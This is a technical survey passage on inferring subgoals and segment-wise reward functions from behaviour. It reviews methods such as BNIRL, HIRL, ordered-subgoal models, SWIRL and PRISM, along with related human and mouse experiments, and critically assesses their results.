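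The researchers made the labels themselves, and they describe their labelling as somewhat subjective around the points where one subgoal changes to the next. Both methods had their largest errors around these points. Šošić and colleagues report medians because a few large errors hardly affect a median. The 70% figure therefore mostly measures how well the methods locate the subgoal in the middle of a segment, rather than how precisely they place the boundaries.

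BNIRL also kept the ordinary softmax formula, so the two methods differed in more than their use of time. Šošić and colleagues credit the improvement to the rescaled Q-values and the new prior together. The experiment does not separate the two effects, so the benefit of the prior alone could be considerably smaller.

### Asking where the model is unsure

As with Bayesian IRL, an observer can ask for demonstrations where the model is most uncertain. Šošić and colleagues tried this in randomly generated environments with 100 states and ten actions. The program started with one observed action in a random state. It then repeatedly chose a state and asked a simulated expert for an action there. The expert picked the best action 90% of the time.

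The researchers compared choosing states at random with choosing them by each of three measures of uncertainty: the entropy of the predicted actions, the probability of the most likely action, and the gap between the two most likely actions. On average over 200 runs, all three measures led to good policies with fewer demonstrations than random choice did.

In these tests, the program could query any state without penalty. A person teaching a robot would first have to put the robot in that state, and some states are difficult or dangerous to set up. A practical version would need to weigh the value of each query against the trouble of answering it.

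### Changes in the data

Change-point detection looks for boundaries without a model of goals. It asks whether the latest observations still seem to come from the same source as those before them. A common method, called PELT, chooses the boundaries that minimise:

$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \text{cost}(\text{segment}) + \lambda \times \text{number of boundaries}$$

The cost is low when the data within a segment are alike. The penalty λ limits the number of boundaries, much as a small η limits the number of groups in a CRP. Robotics researchers still use this method. *PRIMT* (2025) uses it to find key moments in robot trajectories, with a high penalty for walking and running because a steady gait has few important changes. *When to Switch* (2026) uses it to divide demonstrations into subskills, with the same penalty for every set of tasks.

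Here, a new segment begins when the statistics of the movement change, such as when a steady sweep of the arm gives way to small corrections. But someone reaching for a cup makes both kinds of movement for the same subgoal. A person may also finish one errand and start another without visibly changing how they move.

In *Inferring and Learning Subgoal Sequences* (2013), Asif and Ziebart give the example of a pedestrian who drops something in a garbage can without stopping. A method that looks for pauses would miss this errand. They instead ask whether the path is more probable as two direct walks than as one roundabout walk. They assume that the first and last points are subgoals, that any point in between may be one, and that the observer knows the probability of a path between any two subgoals.

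A trajectory of 100 points then has 2⁹⁸ possible sets of subgoals, but only 4,950 pairs of points. The method therefore works through the pairs. Let F(t) be the total probability of all ways of explaining the path up to point t, with t as a subgoal. F(1) is 1, and the later values follow from the earlier ones:

$$F(t) = \sum_{k<t} F(k)\, P(g_t \mid g_k)\, P(x_{k:t} \mid g_k, g_t)$$

P(g_t | g_k) is the prior probability that t is the next subgoal after k, and x_{k:t} is the path between them. A similar calculation from the end of the trajectory gives B(t). The probability that t is a subgoal is F(t)B(t)/F(T), where T is the last point. This result is exact, whereas Gibbs sampling only approximates it. However, computing the path probabilities may take longer than the recursion itself.

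In tracking data from a laboratory, this method placed a likely subgoal within arm's reach of a garbage can. It also found subgoals near the start and end of the same path, which Asif and Ziebart attribute to errors in the tracking software. Nobody knew the pedestrians' real subgoals, so these cases are only suggestive. In simulated walks with known subgoals, accuracy fell as the paths strayed further from straight lines. The method infers subgoals from detours, so noise can create false ones, and it would miss a real subgoal on the direct route.

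### Changes in how the movement unfolds

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, look for points where the rule governing the movement changes. Within a segment, they assume that each state is roughly a linear function of the one before:

$$x_{t+1} = A_i\, x_t + \text{noise}$$

A boundary falls where one matrix A_i replaces another. This suits physical tasks, because touching an object or applying a force often changes the motion. It also suits an agent that steers towards a series of targets and corrects its course in proportion to the remaining distance, because its motion towards each target follows its own linear rule.

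The program fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to short windows of the trajectory, without estimating the matrices, and marks the moments when the best-fitting distribution changes. It then clusters the marked states from all the demonstrations. A region where these changes consistently occur becomes a subgoal. This helps filter out accidents in a single recording but may also remove an errand that someone ran only once. Šošić and colleagues object that the program runs these steps separately and passes only one answer from each step to the next, so later steps cannot correct an early error.

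From five demonstrations of parallel parking, Krishnan and colleagues' program found two intermediate subgoals, which correspond to positioning the car and turning it before reversing. The program then added a flag to the state for each subgoal, recording whether the car had reached it, so a designer did not have to plan these additions in advance. When the researchers hid the car's speed from the learner, the car parked successfully 86% of the time with these flags after 2,000 practice attempts, compared with less than 10% with a reward learned without segments.

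Krishnan and colleagues also built two tasks to show where the approach fails. One is a pinball game in which the player tilts a table to move a ball round obstacles. Every collision changes the ball's motion, so the program finds far too many segments. Learning with the segmented reward was slower than with an unsegmented one, although its best score was higher (0.72 against 0.42). The other is a maze with only one route to the exit. Segments add no information there, and learning took 60% longer.

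*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) later compared HIRL with THEMES, which also divides trajectories into segments but uses a decay function to allow for irregular gaps between records. The task was to predict whether students using a tutoring program would solve the next problem alone, work through it with the program or study a finished example. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, THEMES scored 0.88 and an adapted version of HIRL scored 0.69. But a related method that grouped whole trajectories without dividing them scored 0.85, so better boundaries explain little of the lead over HIRL. Boundaries seem to matter more in the largest of Islam's three sets of hospital records, where THEMES scored 0.94 and the method without segments scored 0.78.

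### When no constant reward fits

A boundary can also be a point where a constant reward no longer explains the behaviour. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) start at the end of the task and extend a segment backwards for as long as some constant reward fits. When none does, they begin a new segment. They prove that this method finds the smallest possible number of reward changes and runs in polynomial time.

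This test can identify some changes in behaviour that do not come from a change in reward. For example, a person with a deadline may stop setting out for distant places as time runs short, even if they like those places as much as before. The method allows for this because it accounts for the remaining time.

However, the method needs the probability of every action in every state at every time. A single trajectory isn't enough to estimate these probabilities, so the observer needs many recordings in which the rewards change at the same times. Shehab and colleagues describe a version that tolerates errors in the estimates. Even with perfect data, several sets of boundaries may fit equally well. The method then works backwards from the last change, placing each one as early as it can. It can therefore establish how many changes the behaviour requires, but not exactly when they happened.

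## Ordered subgoals, and how people read them in others' actions

Someone with a list of errands starts each one after finishing the last, so an observer who knew the list could divide a recording of their route into segments, one for each errand. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016) built a model of subgoal inference on this idea in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*. In their model, a person has an ordered list of subgoals to reach before a final destination. A segment ends when the person first reaches the current subgoal, and they then head for the next one.

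Let the list be g₁ to g_M, with the destination as its last entry. If t₀ is the start of the trajectory τ, and t_m is the first time after t_{m−1} that the person is at g_m, the likelihood is:

$$P(\tau \mid g) = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\prod_{m=1}^{M}\ \prod_{t=t_{m-1}}^{t_m-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, g_m) & \text{if the person reaches every entry in order} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probability of each step comes from softmax rationality for the current subgoal. For the office walk, we can return to the crude action model, in which the right step has probability 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. The list "printer room, kitchen, desk" puts boundaries after the second and sixth moves and gives the walk the same probability as before, 0.17. Under the list "kitchen, desk", the first two steps are mistakes, and the probability falls to 0.0026. Under the list "kitchen, printer room,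 desk", the walk has probability zero, because the person never goes back to the printer room after the kitchen.

The zero is strict, so if someone sets out for the kitchen, finds it locked and gives up, the model excludes every list that includes the kitchen, no matter how far they walked towards it.

### Whole trips instead of single actions

The same job may have several lists of subgoals. A courier who always ends at the same depot might collect letters on some days and parcels on others. Nakahashi and colleagues allow for this with a CRP that groups whole trajectories by list, whereas the CRP in BNIRL groups single actions. Gibbs sampling starts with a separate list for every trajectory, then repeatedly resamples which trajectories share a list and what each list contains.

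Ordering the subgoals changes how the model treats mistakes. In the corridor walk, BNIRL could treat an accidental backward step as part of the return journey. With ordered subgoals, the return journey cannot begin until the person has reached state 5, so the step counts as a mistake unless the list contains a reason to turn back. The order also helps with prediction, because if the kitchen comes after the printer room on the list, someone who has just left the printer room should head for the kitchen.

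However, the observer has to know where each trip begins and ends. The model also picks lists by how often people have used them, regardless of how well each list suits the starting point. Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency should affect this choice too.

### The warehouse experiment

To compare the model with people, the researchers showed 29 adults a warehouse with three destinations and nine items, arranged in three rows of three. Each job has one destination and one or more item lists, and the worker follows one list on each delivery. A list contains one to three items, no two from the same row. Workers may also pick up extra items if this adds no steps, so passing an item does not prove it was on the list.

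Participants first practised a job themselves. They then saw 22 jobs, with eight paths for each, and judged how many lists each job had and what was on them. The researchers compared the proportion of participants who chose each list with the probability that the model and three simpler alternatives assigned to it.

| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lists | Uses the CRP to let paths share a list | 0.973 |
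| Independent | Uses the same likelihood, but treats each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | Takes the longest list that each path completes | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Scores each list by the share of paths that complete it | 0.267 |

The correlation of 0.973 is probably partly due to easy cases, because most of the 63 possible lists are clearly wrong for any given job. But the alternatives had the same advantage and did much worse.

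The participants also knew the rules, so the experiment tests how people choose among lists when they already expect lists. People might not think of lists unprompted. Participants did not have to infer the order of the subgoals either, because workers moved only up, left or right and so reached the rows in a fixed order.

### Detours and coincidences

In this model, a single detour is enough to show that the worker wanted something off the shortest route. Each action carries a penalty of 2, and a step off the route adds at least two actions. With the researchers' setting of β = 6, a step on the route is therefore at least e²⁴ (about 26 billion) times as probable as a step off it. The detour may not show which item the worker wanted, however, because a path often passes several.

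A list inferred from a single path tends to include too many items. Adding an item that lies on the way never makes the fit noticeably worse, and it often improves it, because a list with more stops leaves fewer equally good routes. Observing more paths corrects this. Suppose one path passes items 2 and 5, another passes items 3 and 5, and including the extra item doubles the probability of each path. The paths are then four times as probable under two separate lists as under one shared list with only item 5. But with η = 0.015, as in the experiment, the CRP makes a second list 67 times less probable than a shared one. Its contents must also be chosen from 63 possibilities, which makes it another 63 times less probable. Overall, the shared list is about 1,050 times as probable as the two separate ones.

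The participants' judgements followed this pattern. In one job, the workers kept going out of their way to reach item 5, but they always passed other items too. Most participants still inferred a list with item 5 alone, as the model did. The copy model could not infer this list, because no path contained only that item.

Subgoals can also be inferred when no path includes a detour. Suppose half of the shortest routes to a destination pass item 1. A worker who does not need the item will pass it on about half of their trips, but the chance of passing it on all eight of eight trips is 1 in 256. In another of the jobs, every path was an efficient route to the destination, yet people and the model both inferred two lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3. The strict zero helps separate these lists, because a path that misses item 1 cannot come from a list that includes it.

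### A simulated helper

In their second experiment, Nakahashi and colleagues tested whether the inferred lists would help an assistant. A simulated helper learns the lists from example paths, then watches a worker set out on a new delivery. It estimates the probability that each item in the last row is on the worker's current list. When an item's probability passes a threshold, the helper announces the item and fetches it, and the worker plans a new route without it. Because the helper must act before the trip ends, the likelihood here does not require a completed list.

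A delivery scores 100 points, minus 2 for every action the worker takes. Some sets of jobs had one list of one or two items per destination, and others had two single-item lists per destination. For each set of lists, the researchers ran 99 deliveries and repeated the test five times. After a few example paths, the helper did almost as well as one that knew the true lists, and it generally beat helpers that used the alternative models. With more than two examples, its results were stable across repetitions, while the other helpers' results varied widely.

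These workers were also simulated. They always took the best action and followed exactly the kind of list the helper was looking for. The experiment shows that the method learns quickly when its assumptions hold, but real workers forget items, improvise and change their minds.

### Fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals

The warehouse model extends the 2009 experiments of Baker and colleagues, who compared four accounts of what observers assume about an agent's goals. In the simplest, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change after any move. In the third, the agent can have one subgoal on the way to a fixed goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb based only on the latest move.

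Participants watched "aliens" move through simple mazes with three marked goals. In one experiment they judged the alien's goal when the animation paused, and in another they judged what its goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, with a single visible goal, they predicted whether the alien would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. The table gives each account's correlation with their answers.

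| Assumption about the agent | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal (16 people) | Next route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best account in the first experiment, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. It failed when the latest move suited two goals but the earlier path favoured one. For example, an alien that had walked round a wall was probably not heading for a goal it could have reached faster through a gap in the wall. The subgoal account scored low on earlier goals partly because the researchers set it up to give the same final goal at every moment.

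Subgoals mattered most for predicting the next route. If the alien had earlier turned aside for no visible reason, participants expected it to pass through the suspected subgoal again. They were more confident after longer detours and after seeing the same detour from several starting points. When the alien had only gone round a wall, they did not infer a subgoal. A model with changing goals could explain the earlier detours as changes of mind, but it then predicted more changes of mind instead of the same detour.

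People's assumptions about how often goals change also seem to depend on the question they are asked. The best-fitting probability of a goal change after each move was 25% when participants judged the current goal and 65% when they judged an earlier one. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task may have encouraged people to think about goals changing. Anyone designing a program to copy human observers would therefore need to decide which assumption to copy.

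### Patterns without plans

People can also divide behaviour into units without working out what it is for. For *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action*, Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) made videos from 12 short clips, each showing a person doing one thing to a bottle, such as wiping it, shaking it or looking inside. They joined these motions into four arbitrary "actions" of three motions each and played the actions in varying order for 23 minutes. The motions within an action always came in the same order, but any of three motions could follow the end of an action.

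Their model finds the units from these regularities alone. It treats the video as a stream of repeated actions, like the repeated words in speech, and uses the same rule as a CRP to decide whether the next action is new or familiar. It never placed a boundary in the middle of an action, though with some settings it missed boundaries.

Human observers were less exact. When 43 students marked where they thought units ended, 48% of their marks fell at the true ends, compared with 33% expected by chance. Only 21 students individually did significantly better than chance. In an online version, keeping only the boundaries that unusually many participants had marked raised the figure to 77%. Other students rated the repeated triples as more coherent than other combinations and more likely to make the bottle play a hidden musical sound.

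Nakahashi and colleagues borrowed the idea of an open-ended set of sequences from this work but added planning. A worker who needs item 5 takes different steps from different starting points, so a purely statistical model might have to learn each route separately. A planning model can recognise the same subgoal in all of them. However, the bottle experiments show that people see meaningful units even when the researchers chose the order of motions arbitrarily and the actor had no plan linking them.

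### Where full inverse planning fits people less well

The planning models assume that observers consider every plan that could lead to a goal. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, doubt this. In one of their examples, a robot collects parts for a key to either an orange or a green door. The robot could have collected the orange parts by a shorter route, so a perfect reasoner would infer that it wants the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada expect people to overlook the shorter route and often infer that it wants the orange door.

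Their alternative favours plans that are easy to predict from the steps so far, which in their tasks means plans with little distance left to walk. They asked 47 adults to judge what an agent was making from the parts it had collected. The alternative correlated with people's answers at 0.916, compared with 0.765 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning fitted less well when more parts remained to be collected. The researchers designed the tasks to make the two models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary cases. Full inverse planning fitted some participants better than the alternative did.

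All these tasks also reduce the actor to a point on a grid. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, instead model an agent with a jointed body that handles objects. A plan for building with blocks specifies which hand picks up which block, how the hand moves and which blocks fall as a result. The model assigns higher probability to plans that take less energy. In experiments on block building and obstacle courses, it matched people's judgements better than several simple rules, a version of ChatGPT and a version of the model without the physics. Inverse planning can therefore extend beyond mazes, though the researchers still designed the tasks.

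### The subgoals people set for themselves

These experiments show how people interpret others' actions in small, artificial settings. They cannot show whether real actors have such subgoals in mind, because the aliens and warehouse workers were figures on a screen. Studies of planning address that question more directly.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals to make planning easier. With three options at every step, there are 729 possible sequences of six moves. Someone who picks a halfway point can plan two stages of three moves, with only 27 sequences each. The halfway point is worth using if it saves more thinking than it adds walking. In their model, the value of getting from s to a goal g with a set of available subgoals Z is:

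$$V_Z^g(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \left\{ -\mathbb{E}[\text{steps} + \text{search time from } s \text{ to } z] + V_Z^g(z) \right\}$$

The value at the goal is 0. The best set of subgoals has the highest average value over all the trips a person might make.

In a test of this, 806 people learned to find their way around networks of eight places, with 30 networks in all. They then said which places they would use as subgoals on particular trips. Among the theories based on what subgoals are for, the planning-cost model fitted their answers best. A simple measure of how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places predicted the answers even better. People may use something like this measure as a shortcut, although calculating it exactly would also take a lot of work.

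The link to behaviour was weaker. When participants took one of several equally short routes, their route agreed with the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes. Correa and colleagues point out that they measured the routes and the answers minutes apart, which probably weakened the relationship. The instructions also suggested that subgoals might help, so the study is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they set them unprompted.

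Subgoals of this kind are hard to infer from a route because they often lie on the shortest path anyway. If every trip were like the average one in this study, an observer would need about 400 trips to reach odds of 10 to 1 that a person was using a particular subgoal. People also don't want these subgoals for their own sake. Correa and colleagues give the example of someone who plans a walk to the post office via a familiar café. An assistant that inferred a wish to visit the café would have identified a real subgoal but misunderstood its purpose.

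Eye movements may reveal planning that routes do not. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) gave 34 people in virtual-reality headsets 15 seconds to study each map before steering a boat to two hidden goals. Participants' gaze tended to start far from the boat and move closer, with progressively smaller jumps and longer pauses. This fits planning the main stages before the details. Participants looked most at the places that mattered most for getting from one part of the map to another. But someone might look at a narrow channel to check that it was open, without making it a subgoal.

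In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, people's eyes were most likely to sweep ahead along their route just as they reached a turn. The researchers called these turns subgoals, but identified them by how fast people were turning. The result suggests that people plan the next stretch of a route when they reach a turn. An observer could easily mistake these turns for places people wanted to visit.

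## Giving each segment its own reward function

A model with a single target state can describe where someone was heading but not what they tried to avoid on the way. Two people may both walk to the kitchen, one by the shortest corridor and one by a longer, quieter route. A full reward function can represent the second person's preference by giving the kitchen a high reward and noisy areas a low one. Several methods therefore segment behaviour as BNIRL does but give each segment a reward function instead of a subgoal.

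Fitting a reward function takes more data and computing than inferring a subgoal. In a maze with 127 places and four actions, a subgoal is one choice among 127, while a table of rewards for every place and action has 508 entries. The program has to fit a separate table for each kind of segment, using only the part of the recording that belongs to it.

### Grouping whole trajectories

Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), leave each trajectory whole. They assume that one fixed reward function lies behind each recording, but that different recordings may have different ones. Their prior is the CRP again, with trajectories as the customers instead of actions. If c_m is the group of trajectory X_m, and r_k is the reward function of group k, the posterior is:

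$$P(c, r \mid X) \propto P(c) \prod_{k} \Big[ P(r_k) \prod_{m:\, c_m = k} P(X_m \mid r_k) \Big]$$

Unlike BNIRL, the program cannot solve its MDPs in advance, because reward weights vary continuously and each new set of weights requires its own solution. Running a complete IRL search for each group in every sampling round multiplies the computation. If a search takes 50 adjustments, 1,000 rounds with three groups require solving 150,000 MDPs.

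Choi and Kim avoid the complete search. In each round, their program proposes a group for each trajectory by the CRP rule, and draws a reward function from the prior if the group is new. It always accepts a proposal that explains the trajectory better than the current group does, and sometimes accepts a worse one. It then proposes one small change to each group's reward function:

$$r^* = r + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla \log f(r) + \tau\,\varepsilon$$

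Here f is the prior times the likelihood of the group's trajectories, τ sets the step size and ε is random noise. The gradient moves the rewards towards a better fit, and the noise makes the program try other rewards too. With one step per group, the example requires solving about 3,000 MDPs, plus one for each new group proposed. In a small gridworld, this sampler converged much faster than an earlier clustering method that ran full IRL several times each round.

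A test with simulated drivers shows what a full reward function can express. Two of the drivers went fast and avoided collisions, but one preferred the left lane and the other the right. A third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Given three trajectories per driver, the program sorted them into an average of 3.1 to 3.3 groups, depending on the prior. It also inferred the drivers' rewards more accurately than a method that treated every trajectory separately.

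The groups matched the players less closely for 12 recordings of four people playing a Mario game, each in a different style. The program formed five groups, putting one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and dividing the enemy killer's three games between two groups. Choi and Kim count only the coin collector's game as an error. The group with the coin collector's other two games had a weight of 1.00 for collecting coins and −0.81 for killing enemies, which fits that player.

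This approach suits recordings from people with different tastes, but it doesn't help with the office walk. A single stationary reward still has to explain the whole trajectory, so the limit of 1/64 still applies.

### Modes that persist

Researchers often use a hidden Markov model to let the reward change over time. The person is in one of several unobserved modes, each with its own reward function. At every step the mode may change, with a probability that depends only on the current mode. If a mode has a 90% chance of continuing at each step, it lasts ten steps on average.

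This persistence helps distinguish slips from changes of subgoal. In the corridor example, a single backward step was either a mistake on the way to state 5 or a one-step switch to the other subgoal. If each of two modes has a 90% chance of continuing, the prior odds of staying in the same mode rather than switching away and back are 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1. The likelihood favours the switch by 9 to 1, so the step is nine times more likely to be a mistake than a switch. The distance-dependent prior gave a similar answer, but the researcher had to choose how fast its links decay, whereas a hidden Markov model can learn the 90% from the data.

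Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, point out that mixture models like BNIRL often create redundant groups and switch rapidly among them. They credit Amit Surana and Kunal Srivastava with addressing this in 2014 by using a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process, a relative of the CRP that leaves the number of modes open and gives extra probability to staying in the current one. But the model is still fully Bayesian, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the computation could be intractable even for moderately sized problems.

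In 2015, Pravesh Ranchod, Benjamin Rosman and George Konidaris used a beta process to share skills across demonstrations. Under this prior, each demonstration uses its own selection of skills from a common library. If m of the first n − 1 demonstrations used a skill, the nth uses it with probability m/n, and it may also add new skills. For example, a skill that appeared in six of the first nine demonstrations has a 60% chance of appearing in the tenth. Several drivers' recordings can contribute to one reward function for parking, even if some drivers never overtake. Ranchod and colleagues fitted the rewards with maximum-entropy IRL. This again takes a lot of computation, because moving a boundary between segments changes the data for the skills on both sides of it.

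### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) makes the problem manageable by using expectation-maximisation (EM) instead of computing a posterior over rewards. Given the current reward functions, EM calculates how probable each mode is at each step. It then adjusts the rewards and switching probabilities to better fit those mode probabilities, and repeats. The researcher has to fix the number of reward functions beforehand. EM can also settle on a poor solution, so Nguyen and colleagues started it from 20 random points and kept the best result.

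In their model, switching can depend on conditions at the person's location. A driver on the way to lunch might leave the highway because a toll has just come into effect. In one simulated test, agents tended to give up and turn back at barriers. The researchers removed every trajectory that passed one barrier, and the program still predicted switching there accurately because it had learned the effect of barriers in general.

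They also applied the method to 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. They used two reward functions, and interpreted one as driving directly to the destination and the other as detouring along Depot Road or Jalan Bukit Merah. But in their example trip, the taxi leaves the "detour" mode just as it turns towards Depot Road, and drives along Depot Road in the "direct" mode. The method may have found a real change in the driving, but these interpretations do not describe it well.

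Each mode's policy is also computed as if its reward will last forever. Suppose someone takes a longer corridor to the kitchen because it will leave them closer to the printer, their next errand. The kitchen mode doesn't account for the printer, so the detour looks like a mistake or a preference for that corridor. The more recent methods below plan the same way.

### Smooth changes and abrupt ones

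Much of the recent work uses recordings of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth. The mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours among 127 nodes (junctions and dead ends). One dead end had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse had a reason to go there and then a reason to leave.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), let the reward change gradually. It is a weighted sum of a few maps, each of which gives every place a value:

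$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_k(t)\, m_k(s)$$

The maps m_k stay fixed while their weights follow a random walk. The water map can lose weight as a mouse drinks, which seems reasonable for thirst. Gradual change seems less suited to someone who finishes one errand and starts the next, because the model has to pass through blends of the two errands' rewards. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the reward differs at every time step and each one has to be solved separately.

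Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the method of Zhu and colleagues, instead switches abruptly between a fixed number of intentions. A Markov chain controls the switching, and EM fits the model. Its main advantage is that it calculates the rewards directly instead of searching for them. Under softmax rationality with β = 1, the gap between two actions' Q-values equals the gap between the logarithms of their probabilities. The program can estimate those probabilities from the recorded actions and work back to the rewards:

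$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + C(s)$$

The number C(s) is the same for every action in a state. Behaviour does not determine it, and changing it amounts to potential shaping. The program has to use some value, so a map of the resulting rewards depends partly on which value it uses.

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted the mice's actions better than dynamic IRL did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that intentions probably change in steps. But the two methods also calculate rewards differently, and in a simulated gridworld the inverse Q-learning calculation did better even when both methods were limited to one intention. Part of the advantage in predicting the mice's actions may therefore come from how the method calculates rewards, not from modelling intentions as changing in steps.

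### Adding history to the state

If modes switch according to a memoryless chain, a switch cannot depend on where the mouse is, such as at the water port. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, in which the probability of the next mode depends on the mouse's location as well as the current mode. The reward can also depend on the last few locations, so the reward for arriving at the port can differ from the reward for staying there.

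Ke and colleagues tested both changes in a simulated grid where the agent alternated between home and water and could drink only once per visit. Only the version with both changes recovered the rewards accurately. Versions without location-dependent switching also placed the segment boundaries less reliably.

Adding history quickly enlarges the state space. Sheng and colleagues note that 127 nodes give 127², or 16,129, pairs of successive locations. Most of these pairs cannot occur. The labyrinth is a branching tree with 126 connections, so if a mouse can only stay put or move to a neighbouring node, there are 379 pairs. Longer histories are more of a problem, and they seem to matter here, because SWIRL predicted the mice's behaviour even better with histories of three or four locations.

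### How PRISM infers intentions

Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM, replaces both the chain and the fixed window of history with a small recurrent network. The network reads the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. At each step it gives a weight to every intention, and the weights add up to 1. Fitting the model takes five steps:

1. Fix the number of intentions, K, and start with arbitrary reward functions and network settings.
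2. Calculate each intention's share of the responsibility for every recorded action.
3. Train the network so that its weights come closer to these responsibilities.
4. Recalculate each reward function by inverse Q-learning's direct method, counting each action in proportion to that intention's responsibility for it.
5. Return to step 2 until the results settle.

If f_k is the network's weight for intention k at step i, and π_k is the softmax policy for that intention's reward, the responsibility is:

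$$w_{i,k} = \frac{f_k(i)\; \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(i)\; \pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with the network's weight as the prior. Suppose the network gives a person at the office desk a weight of 0.8 for wanting the kitchen and 0.2 for wanting the printer room, and the person then steps west. At β = 1, that step has a probability of 13% if the goal is the kitchen and 60% if it is the printer room. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives 0.10 and 0.12, so the kitchen's responsibility falls to 46%. The step then counts as 0.46 of an observation when the program updates the kitchen's reward function and 0.54 when it updates the printer room's.

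Sheng and colleagues prove that the updates to the network and to the individual reward functions separate exactly, so the program can make each one without approximating the others. Once the network has produced its weights, the responsibilities at different steps are independent, so calculating them for n steps takes time proportional to nK, compared with nK² for a Markov chain. This saves little time in practice, because in the labyrinth the calculation takes 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in each round.

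A drawback of this independence is that, with PRISM's standard network, the responsibility for a step depends only on that step and what came before it. A program that uses a Markov chain can also use later steps to revise its estimate for an earlier one. For example, if someone leaves the desk by a door that leads to both rooms, their arrival in the kitchen shows that they were already heading there when they reached the door.

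PRISM uses Bayes' rule to compute the responsibilities, but it isn't fully Bayesian. It produces a single best estimate of each reward function and of the network's settings, rather than a posterior over them. It also cannot infer K. Sheng and colleagues also tried a variant with a probabilistic prior on the switching, which predicted the data about as well but produced reward maps that were harder to interpret.

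### What the tests found

For the labyrinth test, Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, as Ke and colleagues had done. With three intentions, the average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL, which correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the action a mouse took. A single reward function scored −0.87, or 42%.

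How much of PRISM's lead reflects better prediction is unclear. In the labyrinth, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step, so the network can use the action to choose the weights used to score it. Suppose one intention always leads left and another always leads right. When the input includes a left turn, the network can put all its weight on the first intention, which gives the turn a probability of 1 without predicting it. SWIRL's switching probabilities depend on the previous mode and location, which don't reveal the action in this way. If the held-out score uses the network's ordinary weights, the comparison favours PRISM.

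The frustration gridworld was a more controlled test. A simulated agent heads for a destination but may give up and return to the start. A hidden counter goes up by one each time the agent meets a barrier. The chance of switching is 15% times the count, up to 90%, and a switch resets the counter. A memoryless chain cannot represent this rule. The table shows the error in the value of each state under the inferred rewards, averaged over five splits of 1,024 trajectories.

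| Method | Error for "reach the destination" | Error for "give up" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One reward function | 2.06 | 6.74 |

In Sheng and colleagues' own figures, a single reward function had a lower error than PRISM on reaching the destination, although they write that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions. PRISM's lead over hierarchical inverse Q-learning is also small compared with the variation between splits (PRISM's errors varied by about 0.4). Memory seems to help only a little, even in an environment built to require it. In one example trajectory, the inferred probability of giving up did rise with the hidden counter.

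The third test used BridgeData V2, a set of recordings of people controlling a robot arm remotely. Sheng and colleagues reduced the camera images to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases, which the researchers named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. The boundaries were sharp and fell at similar points for different objects. But someone who moves a cup approaches, grasps and carries it for one reason, so these "intentions" may be stages of a single plan, like fetching the keys in the gem maze.

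### Choosing the number of intentions

None of these EM methods infers the number of intentions as part of the fit. Researchers usually try several values and compare them. For PRISM, the held-out log-likelihood kept rising with every intention added:

| Number of intentions | Mouse labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
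| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

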